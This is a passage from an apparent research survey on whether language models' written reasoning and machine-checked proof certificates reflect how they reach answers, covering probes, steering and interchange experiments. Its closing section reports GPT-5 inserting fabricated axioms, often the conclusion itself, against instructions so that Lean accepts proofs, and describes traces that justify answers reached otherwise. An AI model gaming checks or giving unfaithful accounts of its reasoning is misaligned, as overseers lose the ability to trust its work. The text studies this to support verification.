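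The model may also not use the information a probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told a model to lie about factual statements and split its activations into thousands of features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in an image model that counts objects, where replacing some activations changed the count even though probes could read little from them.

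### Answers that are readable before any reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built difference-of-means probes for five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions on four tasks, with 500 questions per task for training the probes and 500 for testing them. The researchers used the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the model's own text, to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct.

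Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning behind 50 correct answers per model and task with either an ellipsis or a subtly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges in the table cover the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC | Average accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by removing reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point | 2–14% | 52–78% |
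| Judging social behavior | 0.99–1.00 | none | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The answer is easiest to read from activations where reasoning adds least, as the argument from depth implies. The probes also seem to predict the model's mistakes, since Qwen 2.5 7B got 13% of the anachronism questions wrong and its probe still had an AUC of 1.000.

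The low scores for logical deduction may just mean that a model answers erratically, so I would put less weight on them than Cox and colleagues do, who take them as a sign that the models work out these answers while reasoning. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning on this task and still had an AUC of only 0.69, while Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points and had the highest AUC, 0.88.

The last column matters most for interpreting "commitment" because it shows that an early answer can still change. On anachronisms, a probe could read the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning was written, and the models rarely needed their reasoning, but misleading reasoning still changed more than half of the answers.

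### Steering the answer

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's activations:

x′ = x + α·w

They did this at every token after the prompt, on questions the model had answered correctly, and pushed toward the wrong answer with increasing strength. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to w. Pushing along the probe's direction flipped more answers than pushing in the random one in every model and task, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models. Random pushes still flipped up to about half of the answers, which is what guessing would produce.

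The reasoning changed along with the answers. After one push, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that an implausible sentence was plausible. After another, a model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the flipped cases. In a sample of 200, pooled across models, tasks and strengths:

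- 54% contained a false statement and also failed to support the conclusion.
- 24% contained a false statement from which the conclusion did follow.
- 20% contained only true statements, but the conclusion didn't follow.
- The judge mistakenly passed the remaining 2.5%.

When it judged the same cases again, it gave the same verdict 81.5% of the time.

Every justification had to contain some fault, because all of these answers were wrong and a sound argument from true statements can't lead to a wrong answer. Only the mix of faults is informative. A sound checker would reject all of these answers, which also limits what we can learn from the experiment about certificates. The harder case for a checker is a correct answer with a valid certificate that played no part in producing it, and this experiment didn't produce any such cases.

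Cox and colleagues consider an alternative explanation for the flips, that the pushes may simply have wrecked the model's reasoning. They argue against it on the grounds that random pushes of the same size had less effect, and that inventing a fact to suit a conclusion takes intact reasoning. That is fair for the 24%, but the largest group was incoherent, and its share grew as the pushes got stronger.

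The other explanation is that steering changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer in the normal way. Cox and colleagues cite cases like the limes as evidence against this, since the reasoning stayed true but the answer still changed. However, the steering was still active while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have acted on that word directly. They acknowledge this and don't claim to have edited a decision made before the reasoning. They suspect that w represents a general concept such as "implausible", which determines the answer to a particular question.

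The result also didn't carry over to the one reasoning model tested, GPT-OSS-20B. Its probes were weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had hardly more effect than random pushes, even on anachronisms.

### When reasoning models settle on an answer

A probe can perform poorly even when the activations encode the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance throughout the trace, but attention probes, which combine information across tokens using learned weights, could predict the answer.

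On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, these probes could predict the final answer from the start of the trace, well before another model could predict it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder, graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved as the model wrote. Model size also mattered, as the probes could predict answers to the same MMLU questions earlier in the trace for larger models.

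Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the moment of commitment in traces where the model did need its reasoning. They kept only traces where the model answered wrongly without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. They cut each trace after every sentence, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's confidence p in the answer it then gave. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

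i* = the i that maximizes p_i − p_(i−1)

If confidence starts at 0.1 and is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95 after the first three sentences, the boundary is the second sentence.

The filter guarantees that confidence rises somewhere, but the rise could be gradual. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems, it was usually sudden, with the largest rise typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 typically reached its boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%, depending on the dataset. Words like "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so they don't show whether a model has reached it.

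Scalena and colleagues then trained attention probes to detect the boundary as the model writes, so that software can stop it there. They report that this shortens traces by up to 55%, the best median saving across models and datasets, with negligible loss of accuracy. The detailed results for GPT-OSS-20B are weaker. On the competition problems, the setting that stopped the model most readily saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy, while a more conservative setting saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while only 6% of the tokens were saved.

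They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is slightly uneven, because the test that altered the early part also removed everything after the boundary, whereas the test that altered the ending left the beginning intact. Altering half of the later numbers also changed 28% of the answers, so the model does make some use of the later text.

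A successful check also leaves the answer unchanged. If a model finds 53 and verifies that it divides both numbers, its confidence in 53 may barely change, although a failed check might have changed its answer. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless. Their method measures only which answer the model gives when forced to answer.

### Probes for correctness

Activations can also indicate whether an answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues split the traces of six reasoning models into chunks, each ending in an intermediate answer. They had another model label each answer right or wrong, then trained a small probe to predict the label from the activation at the end of the chunk. The probe's AUC was 0.84 for an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and above 0.9 for the best combination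 of model and dataset.

The probes could partly predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. For the same 8-billion-weight model, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and 79% at its peak. About 77% of that model's intermediate answers were correct, so a probe that always predicted "right" would have nearly matched the peak accuracy, which makes the AUC better evidence. Probes trained on mathematics did poorly on logic questions, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.63.

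Zhang and colleagues also stopped the model whenever the probe was confident enough. This reduced token use by 24%, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that the models don't fully use the information about correctness in their activations.

Nwadike and colleagues object that the probes read only the last layer, after the model has done nearly all its computation for that token. They add that the competition problems may have been in the models' training data, so a probe might detect a memorized answer instead of a judgment about the reasoning. Their number game avoids this problem because they trained the model from scratch and tested it on targets that weren't in its training data. Probes still predicted success better than chance early in the trace, so memorized answers can't be the whole explanation.

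### An early answer and an honest proof

Suppose a probe finds 53 in a model's activations before the model writes the coefficients for 212 and 159. The model may have retrieved 53 from training and fitted coefficients to it, which would be a separate channel. Or it may have subtracted 159 from 212 and checked that 53 divides both. The answer would also appear early in that case, but the coefficients 1 and −1 would record the subtraction that produced it. Mathematicians often work similarly, seeing that something must be true before they prove it.

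The finding would be trivial for a model that writes its answer first, because the answer must be in its activations by then, regardless of how the model later produces the certificate. An early answer is more interesting in a model that writes the certificate first, but it is still compatible with both explanations.

The model's response to a failed proof would better distinguish the two cases. An honest solver who can't make the coefficients work should doubt the answer, while a model with a separate channel might keep it. The anachronism results are mildly encouraging because those models gave up early answers when the text pointed the other way. But that text was misleading, so the models ended up with wrong answers.

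We also can't infer much from early commitment about problems that a model can't solve without writing out intermediate steps. By the argument from depth, a certificate is most likely to carry the computation on those problems. The GPQA results suggest that on hard questions, little about the answer may be readable from activations before the justification is written.

In most work on formal proof, including Kim and Yun's, the task is to find a proof, and there is no separate answer to commit to. The number game is similar, since the target is given and the player only has to find an expression that reaches it. The probes in that game predicted whether the model would find a valid expression, not which one it would find. A prover might still settle early on a method or a key intermediate fact, but a probe for answers would miss that.

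### What to look for in a model that writes certificates

A probe study of certificates would have to look for the certificate's numbers in the model's activations before it writes its answer. For the greatest common divisor of 46 and 39, these numbers include the remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1 and the coefficients −11 and 13. The first quotient, 1, would be a poor choice because a model could get it just by comparing the sizes of 46 and 39.

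The probe should also be tested on pairs with the same answer but different certificates, to avoid the problem Klein describes. The pairs (212, 159) and (265, 106) both have a GCD of 53, but the coefficients are 1 and −1 for the first pair and 1 and −2 for the second. A probe that only recognizes the GCD couldn't tell these pairs apart.

The most useful comparison would be with a model trained on answers alone. If the remainders are equally readable from both models' activations, the certificate requirement probably isn't why they are there. If they are readable only in the model that writes certificates, training has changed what that model computes before it answers. Even then, the model might be preparing text it will write later, much as the iGSM models seem to plan their steps, without using the remainders to find the GCD.

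If the probe finds nothing, the model might compute the certificate after the answer, or the probe might be too simple. The model might also use a method with different intermediate results, as Belay's arithmetic transformer may have done.

Lean would provide much of the labeling automatically because, as Kim and Yun describe, it records the state of the proof as it processes each tactic. Researchers could use these records to train a probe to predict, before the first tactic, which intermediate facts the proof will establish. The nearest existing work seems to be *LeanProgress* (2025), which trained a separate language model to predict how many steps a proof still needs. That model uses the written proof state, not the prover's activations. A similar text-only predictor would be a good baseline, because a probe that does no better isn't evidence that the prover worked out any of the proof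 in advance.

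## Changing the reasoning or the activations to see what the answer depends on

A probe can find an intermediate result in a model's activations, but researchers have to change that result to learn whether the answer depends on it. These experiments are hard to interpret because a model can detect the change and compute its answer another way. Nearly all of them use ordinary written reasoning that no program checks. The exception is a study of models that write formal proofs.

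### How an interchange intervention works

An interchange intervention takes a value from one run of a model and puts it into another. Suppose a model adds 204 and 443 in steps:

204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644, 644 + 3 = 647.

When the same model adds 204 and 243, its first sum is 404. The experimenter copies this 404 over the second 604 in the first run, so that the text reads "204 + 400 = 604, 404 + 40 =", and lets the model write the next number. If the model adds the 404 and 40 in the text, it writes 444. If it writes 644, it got that number some other way. Any other number suggests that the swap disrupted its calculation.

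The usual score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (runs with the predicted new output) / (all runs)

Because the prediction is exact, merely disrupting the model doesn't count as evidence of dependence. The experimenter can also leave the text unchanged and copy the activations at that position, one layer at a time.

### Three-digit sums

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, used this method on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They chose three-digit sums because the model might be able to do them without written steps, so it was unclear whether the model used the steps it wrote. They put the model's usual trace into a fixed format and made 256 versions that differed only in the numbers.

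The next number followed the altered one only 39.3% of the time, on average, across three additions and two places where the model repeats the final sum. Even when the model only had to repeat the sum, after "644 + 3 = 647. So the sum is", it copied an altered number only about half the time and otherwise wrote the correct one.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the model had already determined its answer independently of the trace at least half the time. The result doesn't quite establish this, because when 647 is changed to 447, the trace still contains 644 + 3, and the model can redo that addition.

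They learned more by altering several numbers at once. The table shows how often the second addition followed the change.

| Altered number | Next sum follows the change |
|---|---|
| First 604 only | 9.4% |
| Second 604 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When both copies are altered, the trace contains the false equation 204 + 400 = 404, and the model still relies on it every time. If only one is altered, so that the two copies disagree, the model mostly relies on something earlier, probably the original question.

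The same is true of the answer shown to the user. The trace repeats the final sum twice after computing it. Altering only the last repetition never changed the user's answer, but altering both changed it 99.2% of the time. Someone who altered only the last one would have concluded that the answer doesn't depend on this part of the trace.

Kang and colleagues also found that in most runs the model assigned some probability to both the original and the altered continuation. It therefore seems to use the written step and another source at the same time, in varying proportions.

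### What the model writes after an altered step

In a second experiment, the model could finish the trace after the alteration. The researchers labeled 60 continuations by hand, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with them on 57. They then had it label all 3,072.

| Continuation | Labeled by hand | Labeled by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the error and corrects it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
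| Carries the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Adds a step that leads back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Reasons from the error, then gives the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Kang and colleagues count the first two as signs of reasoning and the last two as signs of justification. The last is the clearest. In one case, the model's steps for 148 + 753 led to 601, but it then gave the correct sum, 901.

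The added steps are more ambiguous. For 252 + 175, the researchers changed the first part of the second number to 500, and the model continued with 252 + 500 − 325, which gives the correct 427. They interpret this as the model working toward an answer it already had. But the model could have found −325 by subtracting 500 from 175, without having computed the sum. A program that checks arithmetic would accept this trace either way.

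Kang and colleagues point out that corrections are also hard to interpret. The model may correct "112 + 100 = 812" because it checked the addition, or because 812 doesn't fit the final answer it already has.

### How an alteration changes the route

The low scores for single edits might mean that the model rarely uses its written steps, or that it uses them until something looks wrong. To find out, Kang and colleagues repeated the swap for the second addition in the activations instead of the text. The model mostly followed the altered number when they made the swap anywhere from layer 5 to 19, and mostly kept the original when they made it earlier or later.

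Their explanation is that the early layers compare a number with the rest of the trace and detect any conflict. A number swapped in the text goes through that comparison, while one swapped in the middle layers enters after it. By the late layers, the model has already determined its next number.

Kang and colleagues next tested attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens as it processes a new one. The attention pattern determines how much it draws from each earlier token. They recorded the patterns from 20 other, unaltered additions and forced the model to use them on the altered traces.

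| Attention while processing the altered trace | Next sum follows the change |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Forced, from altered runs | 14.7% |
| Forced, from unaltered runs | 73.3% |

The control in the middle row rules out the forcing itself as the cause of the increase. The model usually builds on the written number when its attention is forced to match a normal run, but when its attention is free to respond to the change, it shifts away from the altered number. A model may therefore rely on a step in ordinary use but stop relying on it when an experimenter changes it.

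How the model registers the conflict is less clear. When Kang and colleagues subtracted a direction associated with backtracking, which they call "doubt", the rate rose from 21.1% to 56.6%. But the average difference between altered and unaltered activations was nearly unrelated to that direction, and they call these results inconclusive.

The pattern has exceptions. For the first repetition of the final sum, forcing either kind of attention made the model follow the altered number less often. With different instructions, and in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, most steps were followed either almost always or almost never. The smaller model followed its steps more often, perhaps because its training included so much mathematics.

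### When a justification looks idle

If an answer stays the same after a step is altered, that is only weak evidence that the model wasn't using the step, because a backup pathway may have produced the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues, who distinguish steps that contribute to an answer from decorative ones, make the same point. The addition experiments suggest that altering a single number can be enough to make a model switch to a backup pathway, which weakens some of the evidence for idle reasoning. When Scalena and colleagues altered numbers after the commitment boundary, most answers stayed the same, but this may be partly because the model disregarded numbers that no longer fitted.

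Cutting a trace short avoids introducing a contradiction, but the model can still make up for the missing steps. If only one step is deleted, the model may write it again later. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to prevent this by resampling the rest of the trace until similar content no longer reappears. Statements about how to plan a solution were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

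An answer that changes to match the edit is better evidence but isn't conclusive either. Kang and colleagues cite work showing that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway. Forced attention could conceivably do this, although the control makes it less likely.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a strong test must change the meaning of the visible reasoning without changing the number of sequential computation steps. Swapping one number for another of the same length meets this condition.

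Suppose a model writes the coefficients 1 and −1 for 212 and 159 as a certificate before giving their greatest common divisor, 53. If an experimenter changes the 1 to a 2, the model may notice the error and find 53 another way. A better test would copy in activations from a run on 106 and 159, where 2 and −1 are valid coefficients. A model that computes its answer from the certificate should then answer 265, since 2·212 − 159 = 265. If it still answers 53 when the activations are swapped in the middle layers, that would be stronger evidence that it computes the answer separately from the certificate than the same answer after an edit to the text.

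### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers can also trace the computation behind an answer without changing the text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computes a rough estimate of the sum, near 92, while a parallel path uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum must end in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

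Anthropic's researchers tested the second path on a citation in which the model had to predict the year 1995 from a journal's volume number. When they replaced the internal feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. The last digit changed as expected, which is good evidence that the model uses this path.

Anthropic suggests that the model still described carrying the one because it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own methods for doing arithmetic internally. Similarly, if the training data consists of proofs written by people or other programs, a certificate requirement could teach a model to write proofs that don't reflect how it computes its answers.

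Claude explained itself only after it had answered, whereas GPT-OSS-20B, the model Kang and colleagues studied, writes its steps first and can use them. The mismatch is therefore most relevant to certificates written after the answer.

The same method also found a faithful trace. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, its activations contained the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward to find steps that would lead there, as a program might fit a certificate to an answer.

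Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the result for prompts of only tens of words. Failing to find a calculation is therefore weaker evidence than changing the last digit. A formal proof of several hundred tokens would have been far too long for the method at the time.

### Evidence that answers depend on the steps

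Other studies find a larger role for written steps. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) found that in multi-step arithmetic, models compute the intermediate results while writing the steps, not before they start.

*KisMATH* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open models on 1,671 mathematics problems, using solutions from o3, an OpenAI model. A program worked backward through each solution. It linked the answer to earlier expressions that shared a number or term with it, then linked those to still earlier ones, until it reached the question. For example, it would link "13 + 20 = 33" to an earlier "13 + 7 = 20" through the 20.

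The researchers then blocked attention to all the linked expressions, which hid them from the model. Every model became less certain of its answer. They also left those expressions visible and hid the rest of the solution. On grade-school word problems, hiding the expressions changed the first token of the answer in 70.9% of cases, averaged over the models, while hiding the rest of the solution changed it in 10.3%.

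Saha and colleagues conclude that the expressions help produce the answer. But the tested models hadn't written the solutions, so the experiment shows only that they use a solution they are given. It doesn't show that they would depend on one they wrote after reaching an answer internally. The linked expressions also include the line that states the final result, so a model that just copied that line would be affected in the same way.

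On harder problems, the effects of hiding the expressions and hiding the other text mostly did not differ significantly. Saha and colleagues suggest that the words contain more of the argument in those problems. That may be right, but some models hardly seemed to depend on the expressions. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, hiding the expressions changed Qwen 3 32B's answer in only 13% of cases. A model of that size probably couldn't solve most of these problems in one pass, so it may have memorized published answers or used clues in the remaining words.

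The study also found that models assign a higher probability to the linked expressions than to random stretches of the same solution. Saha and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have a similar structure internally. But any model that can do the arithmetic can easily predict the result of a written calculation, whether or not it uses that result later.

### Reasoning models with edited drafts

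*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from six open reasoning models. These models first write a long draft, then usually a short explanation with the answer. The multiple-choice questions covered graduate-level science (GPQA) and general facts (MMLU).

In one experiment, researchers inserted a misleading step into a model's reasoning, such as a restatement of the answer options with the letters shifted by one. They called the model's response faithful if it pointed out the error and kept its conclusion, or if it accepted the new letters and changed its conclusion to match. This measures whether the model handles the edited text consistently, which is a looser standard than requiring the written reasoning to match how the model reached its answer.

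On the science questions, the models did this 46% to 58% of the time. An inserted step had more influence if it was worded as a second thought. For QwQ, a model with 32 billion weights, the rate for shifted letters was 40% when the step continued the previous reasoning and 69% when it began by reconsidering. The wording of an edit can therefore change how important the same content looks to the model.

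In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion of the draft and checked whether the final answer matched the new conclusion. They tested one of the models both before and after further training with RLVR, which rewards only correct answers. Before RLVR, the final answer matched the edited conclusion 41% of the time on science and 82% on general facts. After RLVR, the rates were 30% and 50%.

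This resembles the loss of causal importance that Yu and colleagues found on many tasks after RLVR. The training may have weakened the link between draft and answer, or it may have made the model better at rejecting bad conclusions, since it loses the reward when it accepts a wrong one. On the science questions, the original model already accepted a different answer less often when it was merely stated (17% of the time) than when a plausible argument came with it (43%). A model that ignores an unsupported last line after pages of reasoning for another answer may be using those pages.

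When Xiong and colleagues made the models answer right after the draft, without the short explanation that normally follows, most models changed about 30% of their science answers. The models evidently reason further in the explanation. If a developer lets a model reason freely and then write a certificate, they can't assume the answer is fixed by the time the certificate begins, unless the model has already written it down.

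### Steering theorem provers

*Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving* (Kirtania and Iyer, 2025) reports the only intervention found on models that write machine-checked proofs. Kirtania and Iyer wanted to know how informal reasoning affects formal proofs, and whether strengthening it inside the model would help. They started with 10,000 pairs of prompts for Lean proof steps. The prompts in each pair were identical except that one included reasoning in ordinary language. Filtering left about 7,400 pairs.

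As in the steering by Cox and colleagues, the direction is a difference of means, in this case between activations with and without the informal reasoning. While the model wrote a proof, the researchers added 0.8 times this direction to its activations in two of the later layers. They tested three provers with 7 billion weights each on the 244 problems in miniF2F.

| Prover | Theorems proved | With steering |
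|---|---|---|
| Llemma | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| InternLM2 | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 48.2% | 66.4% |

Steering gained Llemma about four theorems and StepProver about 45, a difference Kirtania and Iyer don't explain. Random directions didn't produce the improvement, so the choice of direction seems to matter. But steering also made the provers fail on some theorems they had previously proved, and the size of the gain depends on the search procedure. With a different search procedure, the steered StepProver proved only 50% to 52% of the theorems, depending on which layers were steered. On 657 much harder problems from the Putnam competition, steering raised its number of proofs from six to seven.

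Steered provers write more comments, which are notes in ordinary language that Lean ignores. In one problem, the functions f(t) = t⁴ and g(t) = 5t² − 6 are equal at both t = x and t = y, and the task is to prove that y² − x² = 1 when x² < y². The steered prover wrote in a comment that x² must be 2 or 3, then proved it from (x² − 2)(x² − 3) = 0. The unsteered prover found the same factorization but split the problem into cases more clumsily. In this example, steering seems to have improved how the proof was carried out more than the idea behind it.

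Some steered proofs were valid even though their comments were wrong. In one, a comment describes cancelling z from a fraction directly, although the proof hasn't yet shown that z isn't zero. The command on the next line also uses the value of z, which the comment doesn't mention. Lean checks the command but not the comment, so it accepts the proof even though the comment poorly explains why the step works.

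A wrong comment might still have helped the prover, for example by giving it extra tokens to compute with. Steering may work through the comments, or it may improve the commands directly and produce the comments as a side effect. Deleting each comment before the prover writes the next command, with the steering still on, would help tell these explanations apart, but Kirtania and Iyer didn't try this.

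The experiment shows that something associated with informal reasoning can affect whether a prover succeeds, but it doesn't identify how the prover finds a particular proof, because the direction is an average over thousands of unrelated steps. An interchange intervention could be more specific. In the example above, researchers could replace the activations for the factor x² − 2 with those for x² − 5, taken from a similar problem, before the prover writes its first command. If the prover then tried to prove that x² is 5 or 3, it must have been planning around the factorization before writing it down.

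## Formal proofs written by large language models

Kirtania and Iyer gave their models finished Lean statements to prove. A model answering a question posed in ordinary language also has to write the formal statement, and Lean can't check whether that statement matches the question. If the model can't find a proof, it can change the statement until a proof exists.

Hardly any research on formal proofs has looked at a model's activations. Most studies change the task or the wording of a theorem and count the proofs that Lean accepts, which gives only indirect evidence about how the model arrives at a proof.

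### Logic problems with invented axioms

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 distort their formalizations to get proofs accepted. They used 303 logic problems in English, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the model has to say whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain, where "uncertain" means that the premises neither prove nor refute it.

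In an example from the researchers' instructions, the premises are that the cat is blue and that anyone blue is nice, and the question is whether the cat is nice. The model translates the premises into two axioms, `Blue Cat` and `∀ x, Blue x → Nice x`, which Lean accepts without proof. It then states the theorem `Nice Cat` and proves it by applying the second axiom to the first.

In most mathematics, Lean's library already defines terms such as "prime", which limits how a model can translate a problem. Here the model invents every term and every axiom. It could add `Nice Cat` as a third axiom, and Lean would accept a one-step proof of the theorem. Contradictory axioms would also work, since any statement follows from them. A proof that Lean accepts therefore shows that the formal theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the answer to the English question is correct.

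Kim and colleagues define formalization gaming as an inaccurate formalization whose errors let a proof pass that would have failed with an accurate one. The definition doesn't require intent to cheat. A mistranslation that makes the proof fail doesn't count, because the model gains nothing from it.

The models wrote the formalization and the proof in one pass under three sets of instructions:

- **Free choice.** The model decides whether to prove the conclusion, refute it or answer "uncertain".
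- **Directed.** The model gets each problem twice, once with instructions to prove the conclusion and once with instructions to refute it. It may report failure.
- **Nudged.** The instructions are the same as in the directed setup, plus a hint that a literal translation may not be enough. They no longer include an example of reporting failure.

In a separate two-stage setup, the model first wrote only the axioms and the theorem, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. It then received this formalization and the English text, and had to replace `sorry` with a proof without changing anything else. If Lean rejected the code, the model received the error messages and could try again, up to three attempts per stage. The researchers ran every setup three times.

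They looked for three warning signals:

- Lean accepts a proof of a wrong answer.
- Lean accepts proofs of both the conclusion and its negation, which can't happen if the premises are consistent and both formalizations are accurate.
- The model changes the formalization in the second stage.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, then judged whether the flagged formalizations were accurate.

### Little gaming in one pass

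When the models were free to choose their answer, Lean accepted 95% to 99% of their code, depending on the model and the collection. They answered "uncertain" on 27% to 43% of the problems, and their true or false answers were right 94% to 98% of the time. Models told to prove the wrong answer usually reported failure.

The judge classified 124 wrong answers with accepted proofs from the one-pass setups and found the formalization accurate in 95 of them. If the axioms are accurate and the proof is valid, the conclusion follows from the premises, so the fault in those 95 cases must lie with the problem, its official answer or the judge. Kim and colleagues found eight faulty problems in FOLIO, seven of which had contradictory premises. In one story, James works in the lab according to one premise and doesn't according to the next. From an accurate translation of that story, a model can prove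 any conclusion and its negation.

With the faulty problems excluded, at most four FOLIO problems had proofs in both directions for any one model and setup. On Multi-LogiEval, 3 to 11 of 100 problems did, partly because of ambiguous questions and partly because of inaccurate formalizations.

Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in one pass. The counts support this, although the nudge seems to have had some effect. The formalization was inaccurate in 17 of the 49 wrong answers from the nudged setup and in 12 of the other 75 wrong answers. On FOLIO problems whose correct answer is "uncertain", GPT-5 produced an accepted proof of a definite answer in 22 of 414 attempts when directed and 36 when nudged. DeepSeek-R1 did so 20 times when directed and 22 when nudged.

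The true rate of gaming may also be higher than the study could detect. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that it had missed a subtle error in six. An inaccurate formalization that happens to give the right answer may not trigger any signal.

### Fabricated axioms in two stages

Splitting the task makes the model commit to a formalization before it starts on the proof. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 second-stage runs, or about 12%, despite instructions not to. DeepSeek-R1 did so once. No software prevented these additions, and the researchers found them afterward by comparing the code from the two stages.

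Two of the 107 cases came from faulty problems. The judge sorted the other 105 by what GPT-5 had added:

| Added axiom | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| A claim with no basis | 13 |
| A claim that contradicts other axioms | 12 |
| A mistranslated premise | 2 |
| An acceptable addition | 2 |

It is debatable whether the common-knowledge axioms are acceptable, since a human reader might take the same facts for granted. Adding the conclusion itself as an axiom is much harder to defend, because the certificate then contains no reasoning.

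GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly as a fallback, often after Lean had rejected a proof without them. The 105 cases involved 88 problems, and on 73 of these the model added an axiom in some runs but not in others. On those 73 problems, runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without one.

Accepted proofs were also less reliable when the models worked in two stages. On FOLIO problems whose correct answer is "uncertain", GPT-5 gave a definite answer with an accepted proof in 90 of 207 runs, compared with 13 in one pass with free choice. For DeepSeek-R1 the number rose from 12 to 55, although the model almost never changed the formalization in the second stage. Kim and colleagues trace DeepSeek-R1's errors to the first stage, so comparing the two stages can't reveal them.

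The separation may not be the only cause, because the instructions also differed. When the model had free choice, its instructions included an example of answering "uncertain", whereas the second-stage instructions told it to supply a valid proof and gave only a successful example. The model also couldn't go back and repair a bad formalization, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may have led it to compensate in the second stage.

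### When the proof and the answer disagree

In one FOLIO problem, one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Deriving the conclusion requires a rule that whoever won the most medals in the host city won the most at the Games held there. In the two-stage setup, GPT-5 accurately translated the premise as a fact about a place and the conclusion as a fact about an event, but it didn't supply the rule. It then added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 answered "uncertain".

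So GPT-5 didn't base its answer on whether its proof would pass. Kim and colleagues interpret the answer as acknowledging that the added axiom was illegitimate. If they are right, the answer still depended on the certificate, because the model must have considered the axiom's content. But GPT-5 might have settled on "uncertain" earlier and written the proof only because the instructions required one. To test this, researchers could replace the added axiom with the missing rule just before the model answers. A model that bases its answer on its certificate should then switch to "true".

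DeepSeek-R1 translated the same premise as if it were about the Olympics, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It correctly answered "true" and gave a valid proof, but the proof was based on an inaccurate axiom, and the judge didn't detect the inaccuracy.

In another problem, this time done in one pass, the conclusion mentioned "a design by Max". DeepSeek-R1 formalized this as a design that Max adores. In its trace, the model acknowledged the change and concluded that the answer was uncertain, but it then answered "true", when the correct answer was "false". The trace therefore doesn't fully explain the model's answer, and the formal output doesn't reflect the conclusion in the trace.

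### Audits of published proofs

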